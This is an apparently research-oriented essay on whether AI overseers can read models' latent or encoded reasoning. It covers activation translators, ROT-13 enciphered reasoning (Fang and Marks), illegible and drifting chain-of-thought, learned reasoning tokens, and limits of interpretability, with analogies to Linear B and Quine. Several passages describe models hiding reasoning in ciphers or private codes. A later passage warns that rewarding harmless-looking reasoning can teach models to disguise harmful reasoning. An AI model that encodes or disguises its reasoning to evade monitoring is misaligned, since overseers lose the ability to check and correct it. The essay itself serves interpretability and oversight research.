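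Some of these details may never have been in the one activation that the translator was given. A linear probe, which reads the activation directly, also did poorly at separating true from false accounts. Denamganaï's second experiment removes most of this doubt, because there the translator left out information that the activation did contain. The model answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï checked whether the hint had mattered by asking again without it. A probe could find this information in the activation, but the translator's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them covered at most 8% of the distance to a perfect score.

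An activation oracle for Gemma did not solve the problem either, but Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text." An oracle might do better with a direct question about the hint. However, a direct question suggests an answer, and the oracle can make up a plausible story to fit it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

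Other evidence supports the translators. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave them activations made by word arithmetic, of the kind in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely the subtracted one. These activations did not come from a passage of text, so the translators could not have succeeded by reconstructing the original passage.

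One task in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is to use the translator's descriptions to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. As a control, which more tests could copy, the researchers also give the target model the essay itself and ask it the question in 32 different ways. If the model can't answer but a reader of the descriptions can, the translator has added something that asking the model would not have revealed.

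### A lens instead of a translator

In July 2026 an Anthropic team led by Wes Gurnee and Nicholas Sofroniew introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Kshirsagar applied to a chess model's latent tokens and found nothing readable. The lens doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it measures how an activation affects a model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Because it produces a set of words rather than a paragraph, it leaves much less room for invention.

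The words also seem to matter for the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that when "France" is active in this form, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked these representations, Claude could still converse normally but lost more complex abilities. The lens therefore misses most of what the model does, including its grammar and its recall of simple facts.

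Written descriptions take a lot of computation to produce, which limits their use. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic also calls these autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. The company has instead used them in its safety audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before release. This is a reasonable use, because the method is better at raising suspicions than at confirming them, and Anthropic's researchers try to confirm what the descriptions suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it.

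### Translators for latent reasoning

At least one person has trained an oracle on latent tokens, with poor results. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe a small experiment that began as an idea for an oracle for Coconut-style models and used a version of CODI with about a billion parameters, trained on elementary maths problems. The oracle's answers were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle answered "72", the final answer to the problem.

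The training tasks probably explain this. The oracle had learned to predict the final answer from the latent tokens, to estimate how removing a step would affect that answer, and to guess the question from the tokens and the answer. All three tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle became good at finding it and learned little about the steps in between. Better tasks would need latent tokens whose meanings are already known, but the oracle is supposed to find those meanings.

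A natural language autoencoder would avoid this difficulty, since it needs only the vectors. The notes propose a similar model, which would learn to write ordinary text ending in the same hidden state as a given latent token. Such a system would still need readable text to start from. Claude can write about the passage before an ordinary activation, but the intermediate steps of latent reasoning are not written anywhere. Researchers could use the written solutions from training for Coconut and CODI, but they would have to start from guesses for a model that had learned to reason latently without such solutions. Zhang and Turner's experiment suggests that false guesses can survive training.

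Precision would also matter more. When Coconut calculated how long Carmen had spent on puzzles, the useful contents of its latent tokens were the numbers 30 and 40. These translators are most reliable about themes, but a description that mentioned only arithmetic and time spent on puzzles could be written from the question alone.

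## Can shorthand and altered English in reasoning text be read?

Reasoning written in discrete signs resembles a clay tablet more than a row of latent tokens does, because a reader can at least count the signs. How much of it a person can read depends mostly on how much English remains. A model may write English in a cipher, pick up odd English usage during training, or use new tokens added to its vocabulary.

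### English in a cipher

The ROT-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13 and answer in English. They collected the model's ordinary responses, converted only the reasoning to ROT-13, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the resulting examples.

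The test had 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. One describes the person only as the first American woman in space, so the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California to reach the answer, Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its enciphered reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%, allowing for small misspellings.

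Anyone who recognises ROT-13 can decode such text in seconds. Fang and Marks set themselves the harder task of recovering the reasoning from activations alone, as if they did not know the cipher:

1. They projected the activations at each token onto the vocabulary, took the highest-scoring token and dropped repeats.
2. They gave the resulting string of words to a small language model, described it as a corrupted transcript, and asked for a legible version.
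3. To score the result, a larger language model compared it with the true reasoning.

Projection worked best around layer 58, roughly three-quarters of the way through the network. There the top token was often the English word that the model was partway through spelling in cipher. Keeping only high-confidence tokens improved the reconstructions considerably, but averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped.

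The printed reconstructions follow the main steps of the reasoning but get some details wrong. In one example, the larger model had reasoned that Hillary Clinton was secretary of state in 2009, under Barack Obama. The projected words included both names but also the fragment "Cond" several times, and the small model wrote that Condoleezza Rice held the post under George W. Bush. The larger model may have considered Rice without writing her name, since she was in office until January 2009, but the small model added Bush. Another reconstruction correctly states that Sally Ride was born in 1951 but wrongly gives her birthplace as Sacramento. Neither claim appeared in the original reasoning.

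ROT-13 is an easy case for several reasons. It replaces letters but keeps them and the words in order, and the reasoning runs to hundreds of words, while about 28 letters are usually enough to solve a substitution cipher in English. Models have also already learned it. *All Code, No Thought* tested 28 ciphers and found that models reason better in those that are common in their training data, and that even leading models struggle with obscure ones. Finally, Fang and Marks changed the model only slightly and left its input and output vocabularies alone, so it could keep working in English internally and encipher the words at the end. They acknowledge that a code arising from reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly, either in the text or in the activations.

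### Odd words in real reasoning

Reinforcement learning has produced some odd text. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 often used the word "marinade" in its reasoning. In one case the model wrote that it must "ensure marinade", then noted which other model a program should call. The word might therefore mean a requirement, but METR could not establish this. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints another passage from the same evaluation, in which the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" come shortly before "Now final code steps".

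A reader has a better chance of working out what "marinade" means than "ear illusions", because "marinade" recurs and the reader can compare its contexts. "Ear illusions" occurs only once, which isn't enough to tell whether it is a private term, a slip or nothing at all.

Milder cases are easy to follow. Users of Anthropic's models complain about "Claudish", such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese. Its developers found that penalising the switches made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

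### Do illegible passages help the model?

A 2025 paper by Jose is often cited as evidence that they do. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found illegible passages in the reasoning of several models, and performance fell considerably when he removed them. But a company hosting one of the models probably caused some of the illegible text.

*r1 cot illegibility revisited*, by the researcher who writes as nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 with Jose's code and the same kind of hard science questions, but used a different host. A language model graded the legibility of each trace, as in the original:

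| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Highly illegible reasoning | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the original host, 42 of the 60 highly illegible traces led to wrong answers. The model did better without the gibberish, when it should have done worse if the gibberish had been an efficient private language. Jose accepted that a bad set-up had contaminated the results.

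Jose still thinks the models got some use out of the illegible text, and points out that it could be better than no reasoning but worse than readable reasoning. That would be enough to worry an overseer. The rerun doesn't rule this out, because it compares illegible reasoning only with readable reasoning.

A faulty host is also an unlikely explanation for GPT-5, because OpenAI has not released that model's weights for other companies to run. So leading models do produce illegible passages, but there is much weaker evidence that these passages contribute to the answers.

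### Familiar words with new meanings

Text can also mislead a reader while looking normal. Sullivan and Koller trained small models on elementary maths problems. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but offers a 30% discount. A model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30, and gave the cost of the dog after the discount as $70. It then correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. The problem never states what the dog cost, and in this trace "the cost of the dog" means the price of the grooming. Someone who had not seen the question would have no reason to suspect this.

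Such changes can happen because the training rewards only the final answer. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the probability of giving that answer is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

The reward depends on this total, regardless of which reasoning leads to the right answer, so it does not require *z* to be in ordinary English. Training on written solutions does, because the model has to reproduce their wording.

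Sullivan and Koller compared traces from reinforcement learning with traces from training on written solutions. They cut each trace at ten points, hid the question, and had three other small models predict the answer. Their test builds on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, in which Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) judge reasoning by whether a weaker model can continue it. For versions of Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. For Qwen there was practically no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller therefore think that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. This is plausible, but it relies on a contrast with a single model, Qwen.

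The Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble reading traces from another training run of the same model when both runs used reinforcement learning. The language seems to drift in a different direction in each run, as it does in codes that agents invent from scratch.

The models used the reasoning they wrote. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with reasoning written for a different problem, the original answer became much less likely. But the replacement also had the wrong numbers, so the test doesn't show that the models gain anything from the unusual wording.

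Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. It would be easy to take this as proof that readable reasoning must cost performance, but their definition is too broad for that:

LD(π) = average over *x* of D( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

*P* is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The definition counts differences in the answers as well as in the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never gave one would have infinite "language drift" even if it reasoned in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model attaches correct answers to the faulty reasoning people would produce, the reasoning must have changed meaning. But a model could also find a correct argument that people had missed and explain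 it in plain words.

### Agents that drift away from English

The best-known case of drifting English comes from Facebook, where researchers in 2017 trained pairs of agents to bargain over books, hats and balls that each agent valued differently. The agents first learned from negotiations between people, then practised with each other and received higher rewards for better deals. When both agents kept learning, their English broke down into lines like "balls have zero to me to me to me".

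Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep one agent fixed while the other learned. Some news reports wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. One of the researchers suggested that agents might repeat a word to show how many items they wanted, but he or she offered this as an illustration of how such a code could work, not as a translation. The researchers knew the values and the final deals, so the idea could be tested by comparing the number of repetitions with what each agent demanded.

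In 2020 Lazaridou and colleagues also saw words change meaning when they trained language models to play referential games together. Agents can settle on conventions without further training. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of agents play a game in which each agent chooses a name from a list and they score if their choices match. Each agent sees the history of its own earlier rounds, and a shared name gradually spreads through the population.

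Any name would work equally well, but the agents strongly preferred some over others. In 40 runs with each pair of names, they always settled on M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob. Only F and J were fairly close, with the agents choosing F 24 times. When they could use the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which they had favoured from the start. Agents built on the same language model may therefore choose their signs more predictably than agents that start from nothing. But the names in this game don't stand for anything, so predicting which one the agents will choose doesn't show that anyone could read a message.

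### New tokens

A model's reasoning can stay readable after new tokens are added to its vocabulary. The method in *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) creates single tokens for phrases that recur in reasoning, such as those a model uses when it backtracks or checks its work. A reader can look up the phrase for each token. The method shortens the reasoning only modestly because it keeps every step.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, compressed reasoning much further. They trained one network, the encoder, to turn each stretch of 16 text tokens into a vector, x̄, and replaced it with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors:

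q(x̄) = the eᵢ that minimises |eᵢ − x̄|²

The number *i* is the new token. A second network, the decoder, learned to reconstruct the text from the tokens and the question. The researchers then trained language models on solutions in which these tokens replaced a varying amount of the opening text.

The codes worked well when mixed with written reasoning. On elementary maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the mixture scored 84.1%, compared with 80.1% for one trained on fully written reasoning. When the researchers replaced all the written reasoning with codes, the score fell to 19.9%. They suggest that the text in the mixture helps the model connect the codes with language it has already learned.

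Su and colleagues say the decoder reduces the safety concerns about such codes because it makes them readable. That is a real advantage over a script with no dictionary, but the codes leave out a lot. Choosing one of 1,024 codes conveys 10 bits, while two arbitrary three-digit numbers need almost 20, so many details must come from the question, the neighbouring codes or patterns the decoder has learned. The translation also stays correct only if the language model keeps using each code as the encoder did. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) likewise trains its codes so that a decoder can recover the text, but then applies reinforcement learning to the model that uses them. That could shift the codes' meanings, as it did with "the cost of the dog".

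Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, went further and gave their models 64 tokens that don't correspond to any text. In their illustration, the reasoning for a problem about a car's journey reads "C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F". An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using these tokens scored 90.8% on a set of competition-style maths problems and generated an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the response. A similarly trained model that used written reasoning scored 92.6% and generated an average of 1,671.

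The researchers call the result a "reasoning language" for two reasons. The first is that a few tokens are very common and many are rare, as with words. This is weak evidence, because Sproat produced a similar pattern with signs drawn at random, and Raghavendra did so with emblems. The second, stronger reason is that the model is sensitive to the order of the tokens. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence, accuracy in that test fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. But shuffling also gives the model sequences unlike any it has learned to produce, which could lower accuracy even if the order had no meaning.

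A bigger problem for a reader is that even a perfect dictionary of the 64 tokens might give only part of the reasoning. In the first round of training, the researchers placed randomly chosen tokens between a written solution and the answer. They let the model look back at the solution while processing these tokens, but not while writing the answer. Because the tokens were random, they contained no information about the solution, so whatever the model carried over from it had to pass through the activations at the tokens' positions. Later rounds let the model choose its own tokens, but it may still keep much of the content in the activations. Ramji and colleagues analyse how often the tokens occur and in what order, and leave the concepts behind them to future work.

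### Kober's method on a token code

Kober started with signs of unknown sound and looked for patterns in how they combined. The same approach would work on a token code up to a point. The five traces below are invented purely as an illustration, and are far more regular than real ones would be:

1. 11 40 07 11 41 08 99
2. 12 50 07 12 51 08 99
3. 12 50 07 11 41 08 99
4. 11 40 07 12 50 07 99
5. 12 50 07 12 51 08 11 41 08 99

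The first step is to count the tokens. Token 99 occurs five times, once at the end of each trace, so it probably marks the end of the reasoning. Tokens 11 and 12 occur only at the start of a trace or right after 07 or 08. The traces therefore divide into groups of three tokens, with no separators between them. There are only four different groups: 11-40-07, 11-41-08, 12-50-07 and 12-51-08.

The groups look like words with changing endings. Both 11 and 12 can occur with either 07 or 08, and the middle token changes with the ending, much as the last sign of the stem changed in Kober's triplets. The middle tokens form a square:

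| | Before 07 | Before 08 |
|---|---|---|
| After 11 | 40 | 41 |
| After 12 | 50 | 51 |

In Linear B, a square like this showed which signs shared a consonant or a vowel, because each sign stood for a syllable. A learned token doesn't have to combine two parts in that way. In these traces, anyone who knows the first and last tokens of a group can predict the middle one, so it adds no information. The middle token might work like grammatical agreement, or it might be a redundant symbol, which agents often send when they aren't penalized for long messages.

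The patterns also fit completely different translations:

| Token | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | money | the first person in the question |
| 12 | time | the second person in the question |
| 07 | add | this seems right |
| 08 | subtract | check this again |
| 99 | give the answer | give the answer |

In the first reading, "add" and "subtract" could be swapped and all the patterns would still fit. We can't tell from either reading which numbers the model added or subtracted. Those numbers may be in the activations, or the whole sequence may be a habit that has no effect on the answer. More traces of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the square but wouldn't settle any of these questions. Shannon's calculation doesn't help either, because nobody knows what a sensible sequence of these steps should look like.

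## Where does the comparison break down?

The invented traces of tokens 07, 08, 11 and 12 fitted two unrelated translations. A researcher who has the model can run experiments as well as count tokens. For example, she can change a question from subtraction to addition and see whether 07 replaces 08. Students of Linear B could not question the scribes, but they at least had texts written in a language, with a fixed set of signs, for other people to read. Latent reasoning may lack all three features.

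### Advantages over the decipherer

Researchers can generate a million traces from a model, but they can't produce more Linear A. More text of the same kind helps less than one might expect, as the word-matching results for Finnish showed. Being able to choose the text helps much more. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could make their own test cases by editing the questions, whereas the tripod tablet was found by luck.

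A researcher can also alter the model's activations and rerun it, although the result is easy to misread. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. But giving the selected neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model depended on, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals. Similarly, replacing the chess model's latent tokens with zeros ruined its play, but replacing them with random vectors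 did no harm.

*Position* (2026) lists further assumptions behind such experiments and argues that researchers should disclose them. One is that swapping an activation does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally idle.

Developers have the weights and the training data as well. For Linear B, this would be like having the scribe's brain and all his school exercises. Anthropic's researchers used this access to trace a model's unprompted Russian to faulty training examples. Outsiders usually can't do this, because the leading companies don't release their weights or training data.

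The last advantage is that most latent reasoners began as ordinary language models. English can therefore help us read them roughly as Greek helped Ventris read Linear B, but it is a less dependable guide. Philologists could reconstruct older Greek because sounds change in regular ways. Nobody knows a comparable law for how latent training moves a vector away from the words it started near. Dilgren and Wiegreffe doubt that vocabulary projection would work as well on models with weaker ties to natural language.

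### What a latent token may lack

Latent reasoning may have no underlying language. That would not rule out reading it, since scholars understood the sums on the Linear B tablets long before they knew the language. The best-read latent tokens also hold numbers, which is probably not a coincidence. But without a language, the reader loses the kind of check that made the tripod tablet so convincing, where the noun had a dual ending exactly where the number was 2. Grammar repeats information, so a reader can test one part against another, but a network has no general need for such repetition.

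Latent vectors also may not divide into distinct signs. Bennett could not be sure whether signs 18 and 19 were variants of 17, but the question had an answer because the scribes had learned a fixed set of signs. Two latent tokens that point in nearly the same direction might be variants of one sign, or they might encode different values, such as 30 and 31. They might also be points on a continuous scale, in which case the researcher would be imposing any division into signs.

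Latent tokens also differ from written records in who reads them. A clerk at Pylos wrote for other officials, so his tablet had to make sense to someone who did not know what he was thinking. A latent token is read only by the network that produced it. That network still has the question, the earlier tokens and everything it learned in training, so the token can omit anything the network can recover from these. *Reflections on Neuralese* goes further, arguing that because the vector goes straight into the next step, the whole chain is like one long pass through the network, and a latent token should be about as hard to translate as any vector from any layer. This seems too pessimistic for Coconut, because its latent tokens are vectors that the network would normally turn into words next.

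Codes that agents invent from scratch can change with every training run, so a dictionary for one model may be useless for the next. Developers who reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless may also make its reasoning misleading to read, because the model can learn to make harmful reasoning look harmless.

### Does every latent thought have an English equivalent?

In online discussions of latent reasoning, some people hold that it must always be possible to translate it into human language. Others ask how anyone would describe rotating several shapes at once in words. One reply is that a model trained on images as well as text could draw the shapes frame by frame.

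Both sides have a point, because "translatable" can mean at least three things:

1. Some English text, however long, expresses what the vector contains.
2. A short English text does so.
3. Somebody has a method that finds this text and can show that it is right.

The weakest claim is true but nearly empty. Anyone can read out a vector's numbers in English. The rotating shapes are not even a hard case at this level, since turning a corner of a shape at position (x, y) through an angle θ moves it to

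x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ,  y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

A paragraph could list the 30 coordinates of three shapes with five corners each, but the reader couldn't see at a glance that two of the shapes are about to collide. A drawing might show that. However, the drawing would be a new output of the model, so someone would have to check that it matched what the latent tokens had contained, as with any other translation.

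An exact English translation of a single latent token from the smallest GPT-2 would take well over a thousand words. The model's hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Ordinary English carries about 1.5 bits per letter, so even a perfectly efficient encoding would need about 8,200 letters. That is an upper limit, because a useful translation only has to cover the part of the vector that affects what the model does next. In Carmen's puzzle problem, "30" seems to cover most of what mattered about one of the tokens. For most models, nobody has measured how much of the vector affects what the model does next.

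*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that most such vectors may have no compact and faithful English version. Word vectors are thinly scattered through the space, so a model can use many points that are far from any word. Latent tokens can also shorten a model's reasoning, so it doesn't quite follow that they can help only by carrying information that would be lost in choosing a word, as the post argues. A latent token that held only "30" would save the model from writing out "10 × 3 =", and Coconut's main advantage over written reasoning was that it used fewer tokens.

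The third claim is the one an overseer needs, and it is true so far only of some results in small arithmetic models. One natural idea is to search for an English sentence that produces the same activations as the latent token when the model reads it. The post gives three reasons to expect trouble:

- One latent token may stand for several words, so the two sets of activations are not even the same size.
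- Quite different inputs can produce the same activations.
- A search for text that produces chosen activations often ends in gibberish.

Since then, natural language autoencoders have learned to describe ordinary activations in readable English, though they capture themes much better than details. But no current method shows that a short, accurate translation exists.

### Quine's rabbit

Several incompatible translations could also fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued this about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his argument and the main replies.

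A linguist meets a man whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and the man says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits and other things. He agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there isn't. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief time-slice of one. "Gavagai" might refer to any of these, and his answers would be the same.

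The obvious objection is that the linguist could point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine answered that the linguist must first translate "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even though "gavagai" means a rabbit part. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a defender of the odd translation can always adjust some other part of it to compensate.

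Quine held that there is no fact for the linguist to be mistaken about, which is a stronger claim than that she might be mistaken. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never settles a theory completely in any science, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that the problem is worse for translation, which would remain open even after scientists had settled on a theory of everything physical. Dolan (1967) argued instead that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence that bears on a translation, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Other critics, including John Searle, thought it absurd that speakers should not know what they themselves mean.

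Donald Davidson accepted much of Quine's argument but found it less alarming. We could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence would stay true or false as before. Davidson compared choosing between the usual interpretation and the shifted one to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

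Much of the indeterminacy in reading a model is of this mild kind, where different readings fit equally well. Decipherers have not worried about whether *ti-ri-po* means "tripod" or "undetached tripod parts", because a palace that expected two tripods would have received the same goods either way. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a change of coordinates turns one faithful account of a network into another. For example, if one part of a network doubles a number and the next part halves it, we can describe the number in between on either scale.

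Other ambiguities matter to an overseer, and she can resolve some of them by copying a latent vector from one problem into another. Quine's linguist could not do the same with a speaker's thoughts. Suppose a latent token in Carmen's problem decodes to 40. It might represent the bare number or "minutes spent on sudokus", and both readings fit every version of that problem. If the overseer copies the vector into a problem about apples and the model calculates as though there were 40 apples, the bare number is the better reading.

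Davidson described a harder case, in which a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds, and Davidson thought no fact about the world settles which. The model's statement that "the cost of the dog is $100" is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have been using the phrase as its own term for the price of grooming, or it may have misread the problem and reached the right answer by luck. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, an overseer can add a separate price for the dog to the question and see what the model does with it.

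In practice, according to Quine, the linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" because she assumes that the man sees the world much as she does. David Lewis turned this kind of assumption into explicit constraints. For instance, the interpreter should treat the speaker as rational and truthful, and should avoid needlessly complicated meanings. Lewis thought that if two radically different interpretations met all the constraints, some constraint must be missing. He later added that words tend to refer to natural properties, so "green" means green rather than "green until a certain date and blue afterwards".

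These are sensible rules for interpreting people, but an artificial network may not use the concepts that seem natural to us. The agents whose symbols seemed to mean "living thing" could also identify images of pure noise, so they evidently weren't relying on such concepts.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Quine's translator could observe only behaviour. Researchers can examine every number inside an artificial network, so they can test whether complete access leaves just one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively.

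The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A program can do this in more than one way. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check is true. Or it can check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check is true. The two methods always give the same output, but the steps are different. When both inputs are 1, both checks in the first method give 1, and both in the second give 0.

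Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they tested every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, by deleting everything else and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted an interpretation as valid if it matched the activations throughout the circuit. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

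A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if a reader counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5 instead. The interpretation of each neuron also has to be consistent with those of the others, but in this network a great many combinations were consistent.

In the second search, the researchers started from two candidate methods of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match by activation patching, which researchers have also used on latent tokens, and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each method.

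That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of all trained networks had exactly one match in the second search, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the network is a little like an inscription with four signs. A richer task should rule out more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found some evidence of this. As they trained the same small network to compute more logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, until there were about four functions. A language model has much more to do but is also much larger, and nobody has counted the explanations for one.

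### Do large models have the same problem?

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, the model usually answered the harder question with "Simba" too. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to produce the answer "Simba" to the harder question.

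Across three models, the full set of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer to 28 questions. For 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

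These subsets locate the effect in different places, but they do not imply different accounts of what the model is doing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five language models the task of continuing a repeated sequence: after A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. They then used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from the models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the method had picked different samples from a set of interchangeable routes.

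They also confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference by using small models they had trained to follow two separate rules. This is reassuring about location, but it doesn't remove the more serious problem in the XOR network, where two different methods of calculation both fitted.

### What could narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique if it lets people predict and control behaviour well enough. For an overseer, that would be enough only if the predictions held in the situations she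 worries about, which she may not be able to recreate in a test.

Limiting how flexible the translation can be may matter most. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, causal tests of this kind can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main condition is that each layer still contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible translation can then use that information to compute whatever the algorithm computes, and the test wrongly attributes that computation to the network.

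The researchers showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Using flexible maps, they perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random, untrained weights. They scored the maps on examples held back from training, so a bad map can still succeed on new examples of the same kind. Raghavendra's false Sanskrit readings also worked on unseen inscriptions.

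Restricting the maps to linear ones, which can rotate the space but not bend it, avoids the problem. But this assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some things in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. In their results, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm as training went on, which suggests comparing the trained model with an untrained copy. A reading is better supported if it needs only a simple map in the trained model but a very complicated one in the untrained copy than if it needs the same map in both.

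### Which differences could researchers test?

The role of English is the easiest to test. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on different proportions of English and artificial data, teach them all to reason in latent tokens, and apply the same reading method to each. If the tokens are readable because of English, the method should do worse as the share of English falls, even among equally accurate models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend studying models that learn latent reasoning during their initial training, which would be a natural version of this experiment.

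Coconut and CODI were trained on both English and written solutions, so a fair test would have to vary the two independently in the same architecture. The looped model that Geiping's team built learned only from general text and was hard to read. This may mean that the solutions matter more, but the model also had a different architecture. The test should also include a task whose intermediate results are words, since a model might keep its numbers readable with very little English.

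Researchers could test whether latent tokens divide into signs by sorting them into clusters and replacing each token with the average of its cluster. If a few hundred clusters preserved the model's accuracy, and random groupings of the same size did not, the model would have something like a sign list. If accuracy fell steadily as the clusters became coarser, looking for signs would probably be a mistake.

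Another experiment could have one model produce the tokens and a separately trained model use them to finish the problem without seeing the question. The first model would then have to include any information the second one needed. The tokens might become more complete without becoming easier for people to read, as happened with the agents that learned to draw for unfamiliar partners.

Researchers could also train the same latent reasoner several times and test whether a decoder from one run works on the others. It might, because copies of one language model start with the same word vectors, whereas the aircraft and vehicles whose codes failed to transfer had learned them from scratch.
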